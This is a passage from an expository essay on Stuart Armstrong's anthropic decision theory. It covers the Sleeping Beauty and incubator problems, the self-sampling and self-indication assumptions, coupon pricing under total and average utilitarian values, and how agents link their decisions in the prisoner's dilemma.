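# Anthropic decision theory and what it assumes about the world and the agent

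## Choices made without knowing where or when one is

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) addresses how to act when you cannot tell which of several indistinguishable people you are, or which of several indistinguishable moments in your life you are living through. Stuart Armstrong set it out in a series of forum posts that began with *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011), and revised it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). He asked which decision best serves the agent's values, using only the probabilities that someone outside the situation would use. He set aside the question of what the agent should believe, which is the subject of much of the philosophical work on such cases.

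Philosophers call this kind of ignorance self-locating uncertainty. More information about the world does not always remove it. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2007) describes an agent who knows which possible world is actual but not her own place in it, because that world contains two agents, or two stages of one agent, with the same evidence. Even a complete, dated history of the world would not tell her which of the two she is.

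Anthropic reasoning starts from the fact of one's own existence. Some of its conclusions are trivial, such as that nobody is born on a planet that cannot support life. In a harder example from Armstrong, people can be certain that they had parents, but it is much less clear what probability they should give to having siblings.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, then put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin fell heads, she never wakes again. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the procedure in advance, but nobody tells her what day it is when she wakes, and every waking feels the same to her. The question is how confident she should be, on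 waking, that the coin fell heads.

Elga introduced this question to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) and answered 1/3. He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had seen similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. He also notes that the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had included the problem in a 1997 study of decision-makers who forget, which gave reasons for two different answers without choosing between them. David Lewis replied to Elga, defending 1/2. Many papers soon followed, and in 2007 Bostrom judged that neither side had gained a decisive advantage.

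The incubator version replaces the sleeper with newly created people. It comes from the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* in Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates either one person in a room or two people in separate rooms. The rest of this discussion follows Armstrong's version, in which heads produces one person and tails produces two identical ones (Bostrom has heads and tails the other way around). Each person knows how the machine works, and none of them has a past. The original Beauty could work out on Sunday, before the experiment, what she wanted her later selves to do. The people in the incubator can't plan ahead this way because they begin their lives already facing the choice.

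Philosophers disagree about whether this is the same problem. Bostrom offers an intermediate case in which Beauty wakes only on Monday, and on tails the researchers create a double who wakes on Tuesday in a state Beauty could not distinguish from her own. He argues that the steps leading to 1/3 in the original also lead to 1/3 here. He reports that Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton would resist this argument, because they treat duplicating a person differently from duplicating a waking. Armstrong regards all these cases as one problem that varies only in how much the agents care about each other.

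### Two rules for belief

Bostrom starts with a case that almost everyone agrees on. A world consists of a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them painted blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90 per cent confident that her cell is blue. But there are two competing rules for cases where the number of observers depends on which world is actual, as it does for Beauty.

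The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives each world its non-anthropic probability, the one an outsider would assign without using the fact of existing in it. Within each world, you then reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. If the reference class is all of Beauty's wakings in the experiment, "heads and Monday" has probability 1/2, because heads has probability 1/2 and Monday's is the only waking in the heads world. Tails also has probability 1/2, which Beauty splits evenly between its two wakings, giving each 1/4. The probability that it is Monday is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The reasoning behind SSA is that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking.

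Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who might exist, given what you know. Each of the three possible wakings belongs to a world with an outside probability of 1/2, so each waking has a probability of 1/3. Heads therefore gets 1/3 and Monday gets 2/3. You can get the same answer by multiplying each world's probability by the number of observers in your position there (1/2 × 1 for heads, 1/2 × 2 for tails) and rescaling the results to add up to one.

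| On waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Elga reached the SIA figures with a different argument. Suppose Beauty is told that the coin fell tails. Monday and Tuesday are subjectively alike, so she should think them equally likely. Now suppose the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. This should make no difference to her, since they need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. If she then learns that it is Monday, the fair coin has not yet been tossed, so her confidence in heads should be 1/2. That makes "heads and Monday" as likely as "tails and Monday". The three possible wakings are therefore equally likely, and each has probability 1/3.

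Halfers, who defend the answer 1/2, can reject the step about Monday, as Lewis did. But then, as the bottom row of the table shows, when Beauty learns that it is Monday she must become 2/3 confident that a fair coin will fall heads, even if it has not yet been tossed. Thirders face a similar problem in a case from Bostrom, where tails brings a million further wakings instead of one. Their reasoning gives heads a probability of 1/1,000,002 on waking, even though the coin need not have been tossed yet. With the same numbers, SSA makes Beauty almost certain of heads once she learns that it is Monday.

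Armstrong argues that three appealing ideas cannot all be true: that the probability of heads is 1/2 when Beauty wakes, that it is also 1/2 when she learns it is Monday, and that she gets from the first probability to the second by ordinary updating. Learning that it is Monday rules out a possibility that occurs only under tails, so ordinary updating must raise the probability of heads.

SSA also requires deciding who belongs in the reference class. Bostrom considers a case where Room 1 always holds a person and Room 2 holds something only if the coin falls tails. You learn that you are in Room 1. If the occupant of Room 2 would have been another person, SSA gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it would have been a rock, the probability stays at 1/2, because you could never have been the rock, so rocks don't belong in the reference class. Bostrom also lists borderline cases, such as a gifted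 chimpanzee, a superintelligent computer, and a person who has never heard of the experiment, but leaves them unsettled at that point in the book.

The choice of reference class affects the probability Beauty should give to heads. Suppose *n* outsiders exist whether the coin lands heads or tails, and Beauty includes them in her class. The chance of being a Beauty is then 1/(1 + *n*) in the heads world and 2/(2 + *n*) in the tails world, so once she learns that she is one, she should give heads a probability of (2 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*). This is 1/2 with no outsiders, 3/7 with one and about 0.336 with a hundred, and it approaches the thirder's 1/3 as *n* grows. Outsiders don't change the answer under SIA, because adding them raises the weight of a world by exactly as much as it lowers the chance of being Beauty in it.

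One reply is to use the minimal reference class, which contains only observers with exactly your evidence. This excludes the outsiders, but it also excludes Tuesday's waking once Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her probability of heads is then 1/2, whereas ordinary updating would have given 2/3.

### Why counting does not settle it

Running the experiment many times does not settle who is right, because the frequency of heads depends on whether one counts wakings or experiments. If a thousand runs give 500 heads and 500 tails, Beauty wakes 1,500 times, and 500 of those wakings follow heads. This is the quick case for 1/3, which Elga mentions at the start of his paper. But heads came up in 500 of the 1,000 experiments, which is one half.

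Nobody disputes these counts. If Beauty announces "heads" at every waking, she is right at a third of her wakings and in half of her experiments. The frequency interpretation defines an event's probability as the share of trials in which it occurs over a long series, but Beauty's situation does not settle whether a trial is a waking or an experiment. Armstrong finds the same ambiguity in the Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A well-calibrated person who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, and for Beauty that could mean half of her estimates or half of the experiments. The problem does not arise in the prison example, because each prisoner guesses once and the number of prisoners is fixed.

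Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. The counting argument alone doesn't support so strong a claim, because a thirder may have reasons other than frequencies for caring about wakings. Elga's argument, for example, doesn't use frequencies. The counting argument does show that anyone who wants to score Beauty's guesses must first decide what to score, and that decision looks much like a decision about what matters.

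### Does the other waking decide with her?

Even after Beauty has settled on a probability for heads, she cannot decide whether to accept a bet until she knows whether she may take into account that her cho

es at different wakings are linked. On tails, she wakes twice with the same memories, the same reasoning and the same offer, so whatever she does at one waking she will do at the other. Even tossing a mental coin would not separate the two wakings, since, as Armstrong points out, she would settle on the same odds for the toss at both.

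Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Beauty's choice on Monday has no influence on her choice on Tuesday, because the drug erases every trace of it, and Tuesday's choice comes too late to affect Monday's. A causal decision theorist therefore treats the choice at the other waking as fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that is best in expectation, conditional on your performing it. Beauty's accepting the bet is excellent evidence that she also accepts it at the other waking, so an evidential decision theorist includes both bets when calculating the expected payoff.

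In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a bet that Beauty can take each time she wakes. It wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails. Suppose she gives heads a probability of 1/2. Under EDT, accepting now is evidence that she accepts at both wakings if the coin landed tails, for a total loss of $80. The bet is then worth 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $80 = −$10, so she refuses. If she counts only the bet in front of her, it is worth 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $40 = +$10, so she accepts.

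Schwarz sides with CDT. He argues that the −$10 measures how welcome the news of Beauty's betting would be, whereas a rational agent should maximise the value of what her act causes. One objection is that if Beauty accepts, she loses an average of $10 per experiment, which was predictable on Sunday. Evidential reasoners can also be exploited. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant in which they accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

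Beauty's behaviour is also poor evidence of her beliefs, since two Beauties in the example assigned the same probability to heads but made opposite choices. Armstrong adds that an evidential halfer generally acts just like a causal thirder, so an observer cannot infer either the belief or the decision theory from the bet.

### The coupon, and what Beauty has to know

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision problem. Each time Beauty wakes, she can pay £*x* for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. The problem is to find the highest price she should accept.

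If the coin fell heads, she is offered the coupon once and loses *x* by buying it. If it fell tails, she is offered it twice and gains 1 − *x* each time, for a total of 2 − 2*x*. Most of the difficulty arises because the coupon pays off only in the world where she buys it twice. Whether she counts the tails gain as 2 − 2*x* or 1 − *x* depends on whether she values a gain at a waking she cannot remember, and on whether the other purchase is hers to count at all. Her indifference price, at which she is equally willing to buy or refuse, therefore depends on her values.

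Several stipulations simplify the calculation. The offer comes at every waking, so Beauty learns nothing about the day from receiving it. Each pound is worth as much to her as the last. A mindless machine sells the coupons, so an altruistic Beauty need not consider the seller's losses. She also maximises expected value, which is a substantive assumption. According to *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025), all earlier decision-theoretic work on Beauty makes this assumption, but nobody can infer her probabilities from her bets without assuming something about her betting strategy.

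Beauty brings two further pieces of knowledge to the coupon, and they are easy to miss because the researchers simply hand them to her.

She has knowledge of the universe, meaning that she knows which worlds are possible, how probable each one is, and where her copies are in each. She does not know which world is actual, because she does not know how the coin landed. The figures in the sums above (a probability of 1/2, one purchase on heads, two on tails) all come from the description of the experiment. If she knew only that tails meant "several" wakings, or suspected that another laboratory was running the same experiment on somebody in exactly her state, she would not know what number to multiply 1 − *x* by.

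Beauty also has knowledge of the algorithm, meaning that she knows what procedure produces her decision and which other agents run the same one. Armstrong takes it as common knowledge that the copies are identical, so each knows they will decide alike, knows that the other knows it, and so on. She can lose this knowledge without losing her knowledge of the universe. If the drug leaves her slightly more cautious on Tuesday, by an amount nobody has told her, she still knows that there are two wakings on tails and what each coupon pays. But she can no longer work out whether buying one coupon means buying two.

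## Deciding for identical copies without self-locating probabilities

Halfers and thirders disagree about what Beauty should believe, but they agree about the coin and the number of offers, and that on tails she answers both offers alike. Armstrong tries to find the right price for the coupon using only these shared facts, Beauty's values and the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility. In a 2012 report, *Anthropics*, he had already complained that writers on these problems overemphasised probabilities and neglected other things that affect the decision, such as whether the copies think of their actions as linked.

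### Why Armstrong gives up on probability

Philosophers usually offer two reasons why a rational person's degrees of belief should behave like probabilities. One is Cox's theorem, which shows that any numerical scale of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if it meets a few consistency requirements. The other is that anyone whose degrees of belief break those rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss.

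Armstrong points out that both arguments leave people free to choose their starting probabilities. The halfer's probabilities for the three possible wakings add up to one, and so do the thirder's. Both also update in the usual way if they learn that it is Monday, so neither breaks a rule of probability.

Hitchcock (2004) and Briggs (2010) extended Dutch books to Beauty's situation and used them to argue for the thirder's position. For example, a halfer takes a bet on Sunday that wins £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. At each waking she takes another bet, which wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2 throughout and judges each bet by itself, every bet looks fair to her. But on heads she loses £15 and wins £10, and on tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she ends up £5 poorer either way. A thirder avoids this guaranteed loss because she turns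 down the bets offered at the wakings.

Armstrong replies that this kind of argument relies on an unstated assumption about how much each copy values the others. Beauty loses £20 on tails only if we add Monday's loss to Tuesday's. If she cares instead about the average result per waking, the waking bets cost her £10 on tails. The whole package then gains her £5 on tails and loses her £5 on heads, so there is no sure loss.

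He counts this failure among his strongest reasons for thinking that probability is the wrong tool here. But Dutch books don't show which starting probabilities are right in ordinary cases either, and few people conclude that those cases have no right answer. A better argument for his view is that Beauty can't settle the question in the usual way, by gathering data until people with different starting probabilities agree. Further runs of the experiment wouldn't help, because the halfer and the thirder would count the same results differently.

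Armstrong also distrusts our intuitions about these cases. Our sense of probability is tied to what we expect to happen to us, and a firm sense of personal identity helps people survive by stopping them from jumping out of a window in the belief that someone else will hit the ground. But our ancestors never faced duplication or memory-erasing drugs, so natural selection could not have favored good intuitions about which of two copies we should expect to be.

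### Two principles

If Beauty can't start from the probability that it is Monday, she can start from Sunday, as Armstrong proposes. On Sunday she has no self-locating uncertainty, so she can plan for her later selves using only the probabilities of a fair coin toss. Armstrong then needs a reason why Beauty, once she wakes, should follow the plan she made on Sunday.

He calls that reason anthropic diachronic consistency. An agent can bind her later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share her preferences. Part of the motivation is that people whose preferences change predictably are easy to exploit. A trader can buy something from such a person today, knowing that she will pay more to get it back tomorrow. People can hold themselves to a commitment by, for example, putting money in escrow, making a public promise, or being tied to the mast as Ulysses was. An agent with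 access to its own decision procedure could rewrite it. Beauty could also decide that she would rather be consistent, and make the effort.

The drug erases Beauty's memory of Monday but not of Sunday, so on Sunday she can bind both of her later selves, but on Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self. The requirement of shared preferences excludes selfish copies, each of whom wants the money for herself, so Armstrong introduces a third principle for them.

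The incubator problem has no equivalent of Beauty's Sunday, so applying the answer from her case requires another principle, called irrelevant outside details. It holds that if two problems contain identical agents who face identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide alike in both, however each problem came about.

To motivate this, Armstrong imagines giving Beauty an extra drug that erases her memories from before Monday but leaves her preferences and her knowledge of the experiment intact. When she wakes, somebody offers to sell her back the missing memories for just long enough to decide about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't pay, because she already knows the odds, the payoffs and what she wants, and it's hard to see what she could remember that would change her mind. Armstrong adds that the earlier Beauty certainly wouldn't want her later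 self to spend money on remembering her.

### The price of the coupon

Beauty's decision now depends on what she values. Once the drug has removed her memory of Monday, we can no longer assume that she cares about herself on both days. In Armstrong's example, it isn't obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three. He therefore works through several idealised sets of values.

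The simplest belongs to the non-indexical agent, whose preferences make no reference to herself. She is devoted to a cause, and her own life and pleasure matter only as means to it. Armstrong's examples of causes include making paperclips, raising shareholder value and awaiting the Messiah. Any profit from the coupons goes to the cause, whichever Beauty earns it. On Sunday she considers a plan to buy at price *x* whenever she wakes:

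- On heads, which has probability 1/2, she buys once and the cause loses *x*.
- On tails, which also has probability 1/2, she buys twice and gains 1 − *x* each time, so the cause gains 2(1 − *x*).
- The expected gain is 1/2 × (2(1 − *x*) − *x*), which comes to 1 − 3*x*/2.

This is zero when *x* is 2/3, so she wants her later selves to buy at any price below £2/3 (about 67p) and refuse at any higher price. At 60p, the cause loses 60p on heads and gains 80p on tails, an average gain of 10p per experiment. At 70p, it loses 70p on heads and gains 60p on tails.

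The commitment changes what some Beauties do. Suppose Beauty becomes a halfer after waking and considers only the coupon in front of her. She then refuses to buy it for 60p because she thinks it has only a 1/2 chance of paying £1. On Sunday she can see that refusing will cost the cause 10p on average, so she has a good reason to commit in advance to buying.

Armstrong describes the £2/3 price as "SIA-like" because it is the price most people would expect from a thirder. If tails has a probability of 2/3, a coupon that pays £1 on tails is worth £2/3. Beauty reaches the same price here by giving tails a probability of 1/2 and counting two coupons. An evidential halfer would do the same calculation on waking. In a footnote, Armstrong says that ADT resembles evidential decision theory more than causal decision theory but has different foundations. Here those foundations are the plan Beauty makes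 on Sunday and her ability to stick to it.

A total utilitarian Beauty values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, her own included. Money matters to her because it makes the person who receives it better off. On heads, one person loses *x*. On tails, two people (or two stages of one person) each gain 1 − *x*, and she adds the gains together:

1/2 × (2(1 − *x*) − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2.

Her indifference price is therefore also £2/3. The number of other people doesn't affect it, because their wellbeing is the same whether she buys or not. She can begrudge other people small benefits and still reach the same price, as long as she doesn't mind which copy of herself gets the money.

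The average utilitarian adds up wellbeing in the same way but then divides by the number of people. Suppose that she counts only her own copies, and treats Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's as two people because they won't remember each other. On heads, the average changes by −*x*. On tails, two people gain 1 − *x* each, so the average goes up by 2(1 − *x*)/2, or 1 − *x*. The expected change is

1/2 × ((1 − *x*) − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

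and her indifference price is 50p. This is the halfer's price, or in Armstrong's label "SSA-like". Unlike a halfer who ignores her other waking, this Beauty knows perfectly well that on tails she will buy two coupons. She just doesn't think that the same gain for two people is better than that gain for one.

The difference grows with the number of wakings. If tails brings *N* wakings instead of two, the total utilitarian's price rises to *N*/(*N* + 1), while the average utilitarian's stays at 1/2. In Bostrom's version, where tails brings a million further wakings, the total utilitarian will pay almost the full £1 for each coupon. A thirder here is almost certain that the coin fell tails, which many people find absurd. The total utilitarian doesn't share that belief. She risks one small loss on heads for the chance of a million and one small gains on tails, as anyone who wanted to maximise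 the total would.

### From Beauty to the incubator

Nobody existed before the people in the incubator to make a commitment on their behalf, so consistency over time can't settle what they should do. Armstrong changes the story slightly by supposing that the machine made them by copying an original person, once on heads and twice on tails. She could have reasoned exactly as Beauty did on Sunday and bound her copies to the result.

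The original person is an outside detail. With or without her, the same people are in the same rooms, with the same offer, payoffs and fair coin. By the second principle, they should make the same decision in both cases. The incubator's people therefore pay up to £2/3 if they serve a common cause or are total utilitarians, and up to £1/2 if they average over the copies. Armstrong considers averaging more natural here than in Beauty's own case, because the copies are separate people.

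This argument relies heavily on the imaginary memory drug. People copied from an original would normally remember her and her commitment, whereas the incubator's people have no original or commitment to remember. We have to accept that a commitment still binds people after they have all forgotten it, and then that it would bind them equally if nobody had made it. A critic can accept Beauty's Sunday plan and still reject this step.

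Brian Tomasik's view offers a more direct way to think about the incubator. His *Anthropics without Reference Classes* had tried to work out how an observer should locate herself among others, but in February 2015 he added a note saying that most of his reasoning had been confused. Citing ADT, he now recommended thinking of yourself as all of your copies at once and relying on the non-anthropic probabilities. On his view, the person in the incubator is all of the people in her position, so she can ask what they should all do without imagining an original who planned for her.

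### Outsiders and the reference class

So far the average utilitarian has averaged only over her copies. If she cares about other people too, they belong in the average even though nobody offers them a coupon. Suppose that there are *W* of these outsiders, and that they exist however the coin falls. The heads world then contains 1 + *W* people and the tails world 2 + *W*. Buying lowers the average by *x*/(1 + *W*) on heads and raises it by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *W*) on tails. The two worlds are equally probable, so she is indifferent when the loss equals the gain:

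2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *W*) = *x*/(1 + *W*).

Multiplying out gives 2(1 − *x*)(1 + *W*) = *x*(2 + *W*), and collecting the terms in *x* gives

*x* = 2(1 + *W*)/(4 + 3*W*).

| Outsiders she counts | Average utilitarian's price | Total utilitarian's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| 1 | £0.57 | £0.67 |
| 10 | £0.65 | £0.67 |
| 100 | £0.66 | £0.67 |

The price rises towards £2/3 as the number of outsiders grows, because the second copy then makes less difference to the size of the population. With no outsiders, tails doubles the number of people and so halves the effect of each pound on the average. With a hundred outsiders, there are 101 people under heads and 102 under tails. Dividing by such similar numbers barely affects the comparison, so she chooses almost as a total utilitarian would.

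Armstrong calls this closely analogous to how a halfer's answers move towards a thirder's as her reference class grows. For this coupon the two effects are identical. With *W* outsiders, the SSA probability of heads is (2 + *W*)/(4 + 3*W*), so the probability of tails is 2(1 + *W*)/(4 + 3*W*), which equals the average utilitarian's price.

The formulas match because both calculations use the same fractions, 1/(1 + *W*) on heads and 2/(2 + *W*) on tails. Under SSA, these are the chances of being a Beauty in each world. For the average utilitarian, they are the Beauties' share of the population, which is how much the average rises when every Beauty gains a pound.

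Armstrong thinks it is very odd for the probability of a coin toss to depend on which bystanders Beauty classifies with herself, but much less odd for her choices to depend on whom she cares about. Philosophers already knew that average utilitarians change their decisions when the population they care about changes. Bostrom wondered whether a gifted chimpanzee belongs in the reference class, and an average utilitarian still has to decide whether it belongs in the average. But people already have ways of arguing about the moral standing of chimpanzees, and nobody has offered a comparable way of arguing about reference classes. The average utilitarian must also know how large *W* is, which requires more knowledge of the universe than Beauty's first calculation did.

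### Are values doing the work of beliefs?

Two Beauties with the same evidence and the same coin pay different prices because they care about different things. A natural objection is that Armstrong answers a factual question with ethics.

Wei Dai had already pointed out this feature in his own updateless decision theory (UDT), writing in *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher* that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". A UDT agent chooses the policy that is best by a fixed prior, without first updating on what it observes. Armstrong describes ADT as the version of UDT for anthropic problems. Dai's example comes from Bostrom. Physicists are left with two otherwise equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them they don't need to run the experiment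 that would decide between the theories, because the larger universe is almost certainly the real one.

Dai supposes that the experiment costs a dollar, and that if the physicists skip it and assume the larger universe when the smaller one is real, a power plant explodes and kills somebody. About a trillion times as many people make this decision in the larger universe as in the smaller one, so skipping the experiment saves about a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Whether they should skip it then depends on whether a trillion tiny benefits can outweigh a death, which is a familiar problem in ethics.

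Dai did not say whether to reason from probability to ethics or from ethics to probability. People could adjust whichever views they held less firmly, and he had tried both directions. One commenter on his post started from ethics. He cared only about whichever universe was real, so he thought the physicists should pay the dollar, and he concluded that he must implicitly reject SIA. Others disliked linking the two. One wanted to base morality on epistemology, not the reverse. Another thought that UDT corrected some mistakes but then shifted the problem to an unspecified "preference". A third warned that the link allows a bad intuition in one area to distort the other.

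A commenter on Armstrong's later post, *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, made the same complaint about ADT. He wrote that being able to model one thing as another doesn't make the model true, and that Armstrong should have dealt with anthropics and morality separately. Armstrong answered that he couldn't separate them, because he saw no meaning in anthropic probabilities on their own. Ordinarily, a probability describes what you should expect to see, and you can make this precise by assigning a penalty to wrong predictions. When there are copies, you also have to decide how to combine their penalties.

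A standard penalty for wrong predictions shows what he means. Suppose Beauty states a probability *h* for heads each time she wakes, and her penalty is the square of her error. She incurs (1 − *h*)² once on heads and *h*² twice on tails. If she wants the smallest expected total, she minimises 1/2 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/2 × 2*h*², and the best answer is 1/3. If she wants the smallest expected average per waking, she minimises 1/2 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/2 × *h*², and the best answer is 1/2. So even if Beauty cares only about accuracy, she has to choose between the total and the average before she can name a probability.

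Another commenter defended ADT with a case that involves no copies. A person, A, guesses how a fair coin landed. If A correctly guesses heads, she gets $100. If she correctly guesses tails, two strangers get $100 each. A selfish A should guess heads, which is worth $50 to her on average, while an A who cares equally about all three people should guess tails, which is worth $100 to the group on average. The right guess depends on A's values, but nobody thinks this makes the probability of heads an ethical question. Every decision theory needs values to recommend anything, so it is unfair to object that ADT needs them too.

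In the same discussion, the critic suggested that a decision theory could report betting odds and leave out probabilities. Armstrong agreed, and said that ADT does this without difficulty. A problem arises only when someone interprets the odds as probabilities, because they must then say how much a reward to two copies is worth compared with a reward to one.

This is a good defence of ADT as a guide to action, but it leaves out belief. A's probability for heads is 1/2 whatever her values are. The critic wanted a similar probability for Beauty, and Armstrong answers that there isn't one. That is a further claim about belief, and it needs the argument about totals and averages to support it. A thirder who accepts Elga's argument for 1/3 could agree with every price in the table and still think that Beauty's question has a right answer.

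The reviewers of Armstrong's paper seem to have felt much the same. In a comment on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, he recalled that many philosophy journals had rejected the paper. Some reviewers thought the subject wasn't important enough, and others were committed to a probability view and disliked an approach based on decisions. He said he might also have explained it badly, though the reviewers disagreed about which parts were bad.

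Betting and believing differ most in the Doomsday argument. Its defenders use SSA to argue that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests, since any given person is more likely to be among the first humans if fewer humans ever live. Armstrong turns this into a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives some danger, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event occurs. Suppose each has a probability of 1/2, and survival would make the total number of humans who ever live a hundred times larger. An average utilitarian values a pound a hundred times less in the larger population. The survival coupon pays only in that population, while the other coupon has an even chance of paying in the smaller one. The other coupon is therefore worth about fifty times as much to her, so she bets as if doom were nearly certain, although she gives it a probability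 of 1/2.

Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox and leaves only a quirk of average utilitarianism. A commenter on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, who otherwise admired the theory, replied that the original doomsday argument had nothing to do with anyone's preferences. Its defenders update on their position in the order of human births and conclude that doom is near. Armstrong has explained why a person might bet on doom without believing in it, but someone who only wants to know how long humanity is likely to last still has to decide whether that update is sound.

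## Linking the decisions of agents who differ

The prices worked out so far depend on Beauty's copies being identical, because the principles behind them cover only identical agents who face identical choices. Those principles would no longer apply if one copy disliked trading or was fond of coupons. Armstrong designed ADT proper to cover these cases too. It relies on a belief that two agents can share about how their decisions are related, rather than on the agents being identical.

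### Beliefs that come true if both agents hold them

A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. For example, "we decide alike" and "we decide oppositely" are both linkings. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $5 and the other gets nothing. A player who treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, since this earns her $2 more if the other cooperates and $1 more if the other defects.

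Suppose the players are twins who reason in exactly the same way. If both believe they decide alike, each expects $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so both cooperate and the belief turns out true. If both believe they decide oppositely, each expects $0 from cooperating and $5 from defecting, so both defect and the belief turns out false.

Exact twins will decide alike whatever they believe, so they can safely assume that they will. The assumption is less safe for agents who are only nearly identical. In the 2011 version of the theory, Armstrong imagined two agents who run the same algorithm, except that one has an extra line telling her to assume that they will decide alike. Without that line, both would defect. With it, she cooperates while the other still defects, so acting on the assumption makes it false. Both agents would cooperate only if both had the line.

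He also distinguished linked decisions from decisions that merely match. Beauty and a stranger would each pick up a £20 note from the pavement. If Beauty left hers, her copy would leave its note too, but the stranger would still pick his up.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The argument for cooperating with people who think as you do is older than ADT. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted a 1983 magazine column describing how he had tried it on twenty friends. He told them to maximise their own winnings and not to consult anyone. Each sent him one choice, which he played against the other nineteen at the payoffs above. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

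He expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Hofstadter thought the defectors had overlooked part of the argument. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone determines what to do in the dilemma, it must lead every rational player to the same choice. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player prefers that everyone cooperate. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so. He described cooperation among them as a "self-reinforcing solution", which is close to what Armstrong means by self-confirming.

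One friend, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone thought as he did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that his best reply was to defect. He had used his similarity to the others to predict their choices, but ignored it when making his own.

Hardly any of Hofstadter's friends held the belief in question, so the results don't refute him. Even some of those who cooperated did so for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector. But the results count against Hofstadter's claim that rational people will arrive at the belief by themselves. ADT doesn't depend on that claim, because it requires only two agents who are each willing to adopt the linking if the other will.

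### What an ADT agent does

Armstrong defines an ADT agent as one who would implement a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. Given that linking, this agent chooses whatever maximises her expected utility, using non-anthropic probabilities for the possible worlds. When Beauty's copies share a cause, "we decide alike" is self-confirming at every price, and the calculation gives the familiar £2/3.

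She is protected from exploitation because she links her decision only to those of agents "who would do the same". If the other player will defect regardless, she does not link her decision to theirs, so she also defects and gets $1, as a causal reasoner would. Against another ADT agent, she gets $3.

Following the same theory isn't enough to link two agents' decisions. Armstrong considers a large universe in which all the philosophers follow ADT, but some are altruistic and others selfish. An altruist won't count the selfish philosophers' bets as consequences of her own, because their values would lead them to bet differently even if everyone believed that they would all bet alike.

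Armstrong claims only that following the theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. His principles determine the right price for identical agents, but they don't require agents who differ to link their decisions. An agent who refuses to do so isn't inconsistent, but she misses out on the extra $2.

In 2011 he had tried to go further with an axiom that agents should decide alike in two situations if the possible linked decisions are the same and everyone agrees on the same best one. This let him replace agents who differ with identical ones, as long as the best decision stayed the same. The axiom doesn't cover agents who disagree about which joint decision is best.

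### When one agent likes the coupon more

Armstrong gives the example of two non-indexical agents devoted to the same cause. They face the usual choice of whether to buy a coupon, with one buyer if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each agent has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value. Armstrong says that "we decide alike" is self-confirming if the price is below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus 5p, but fails at prices in between.

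At the lower end, if an agent has no special liking for the coupon and believes the decisions are linked, she expects to gain 1 − 3*x*/2 by buying at price *x*, so she buys below £2/3. An agent who likes the coupon will also buy at those prices, which makes the belief true.

The upper end depends on whose liking counts. Suppose that each agent enjoys only her own coupon, and enjoys it whether or not it pays out. If she believes the linking, then buying at price *x* gives her

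- on heads, −*x* + 0.05
- on tails, 2(1 − *x*) + 0.05

The average is 1.05 − 3*x*/2, which is zero when *x* = 1.05/1.5 = 0.70. So she stops buying at 70p, and the linking fails only between about 66.7p and 70p. (If she values the coupon extra only when it pays out, she stops at about 68.3p.)

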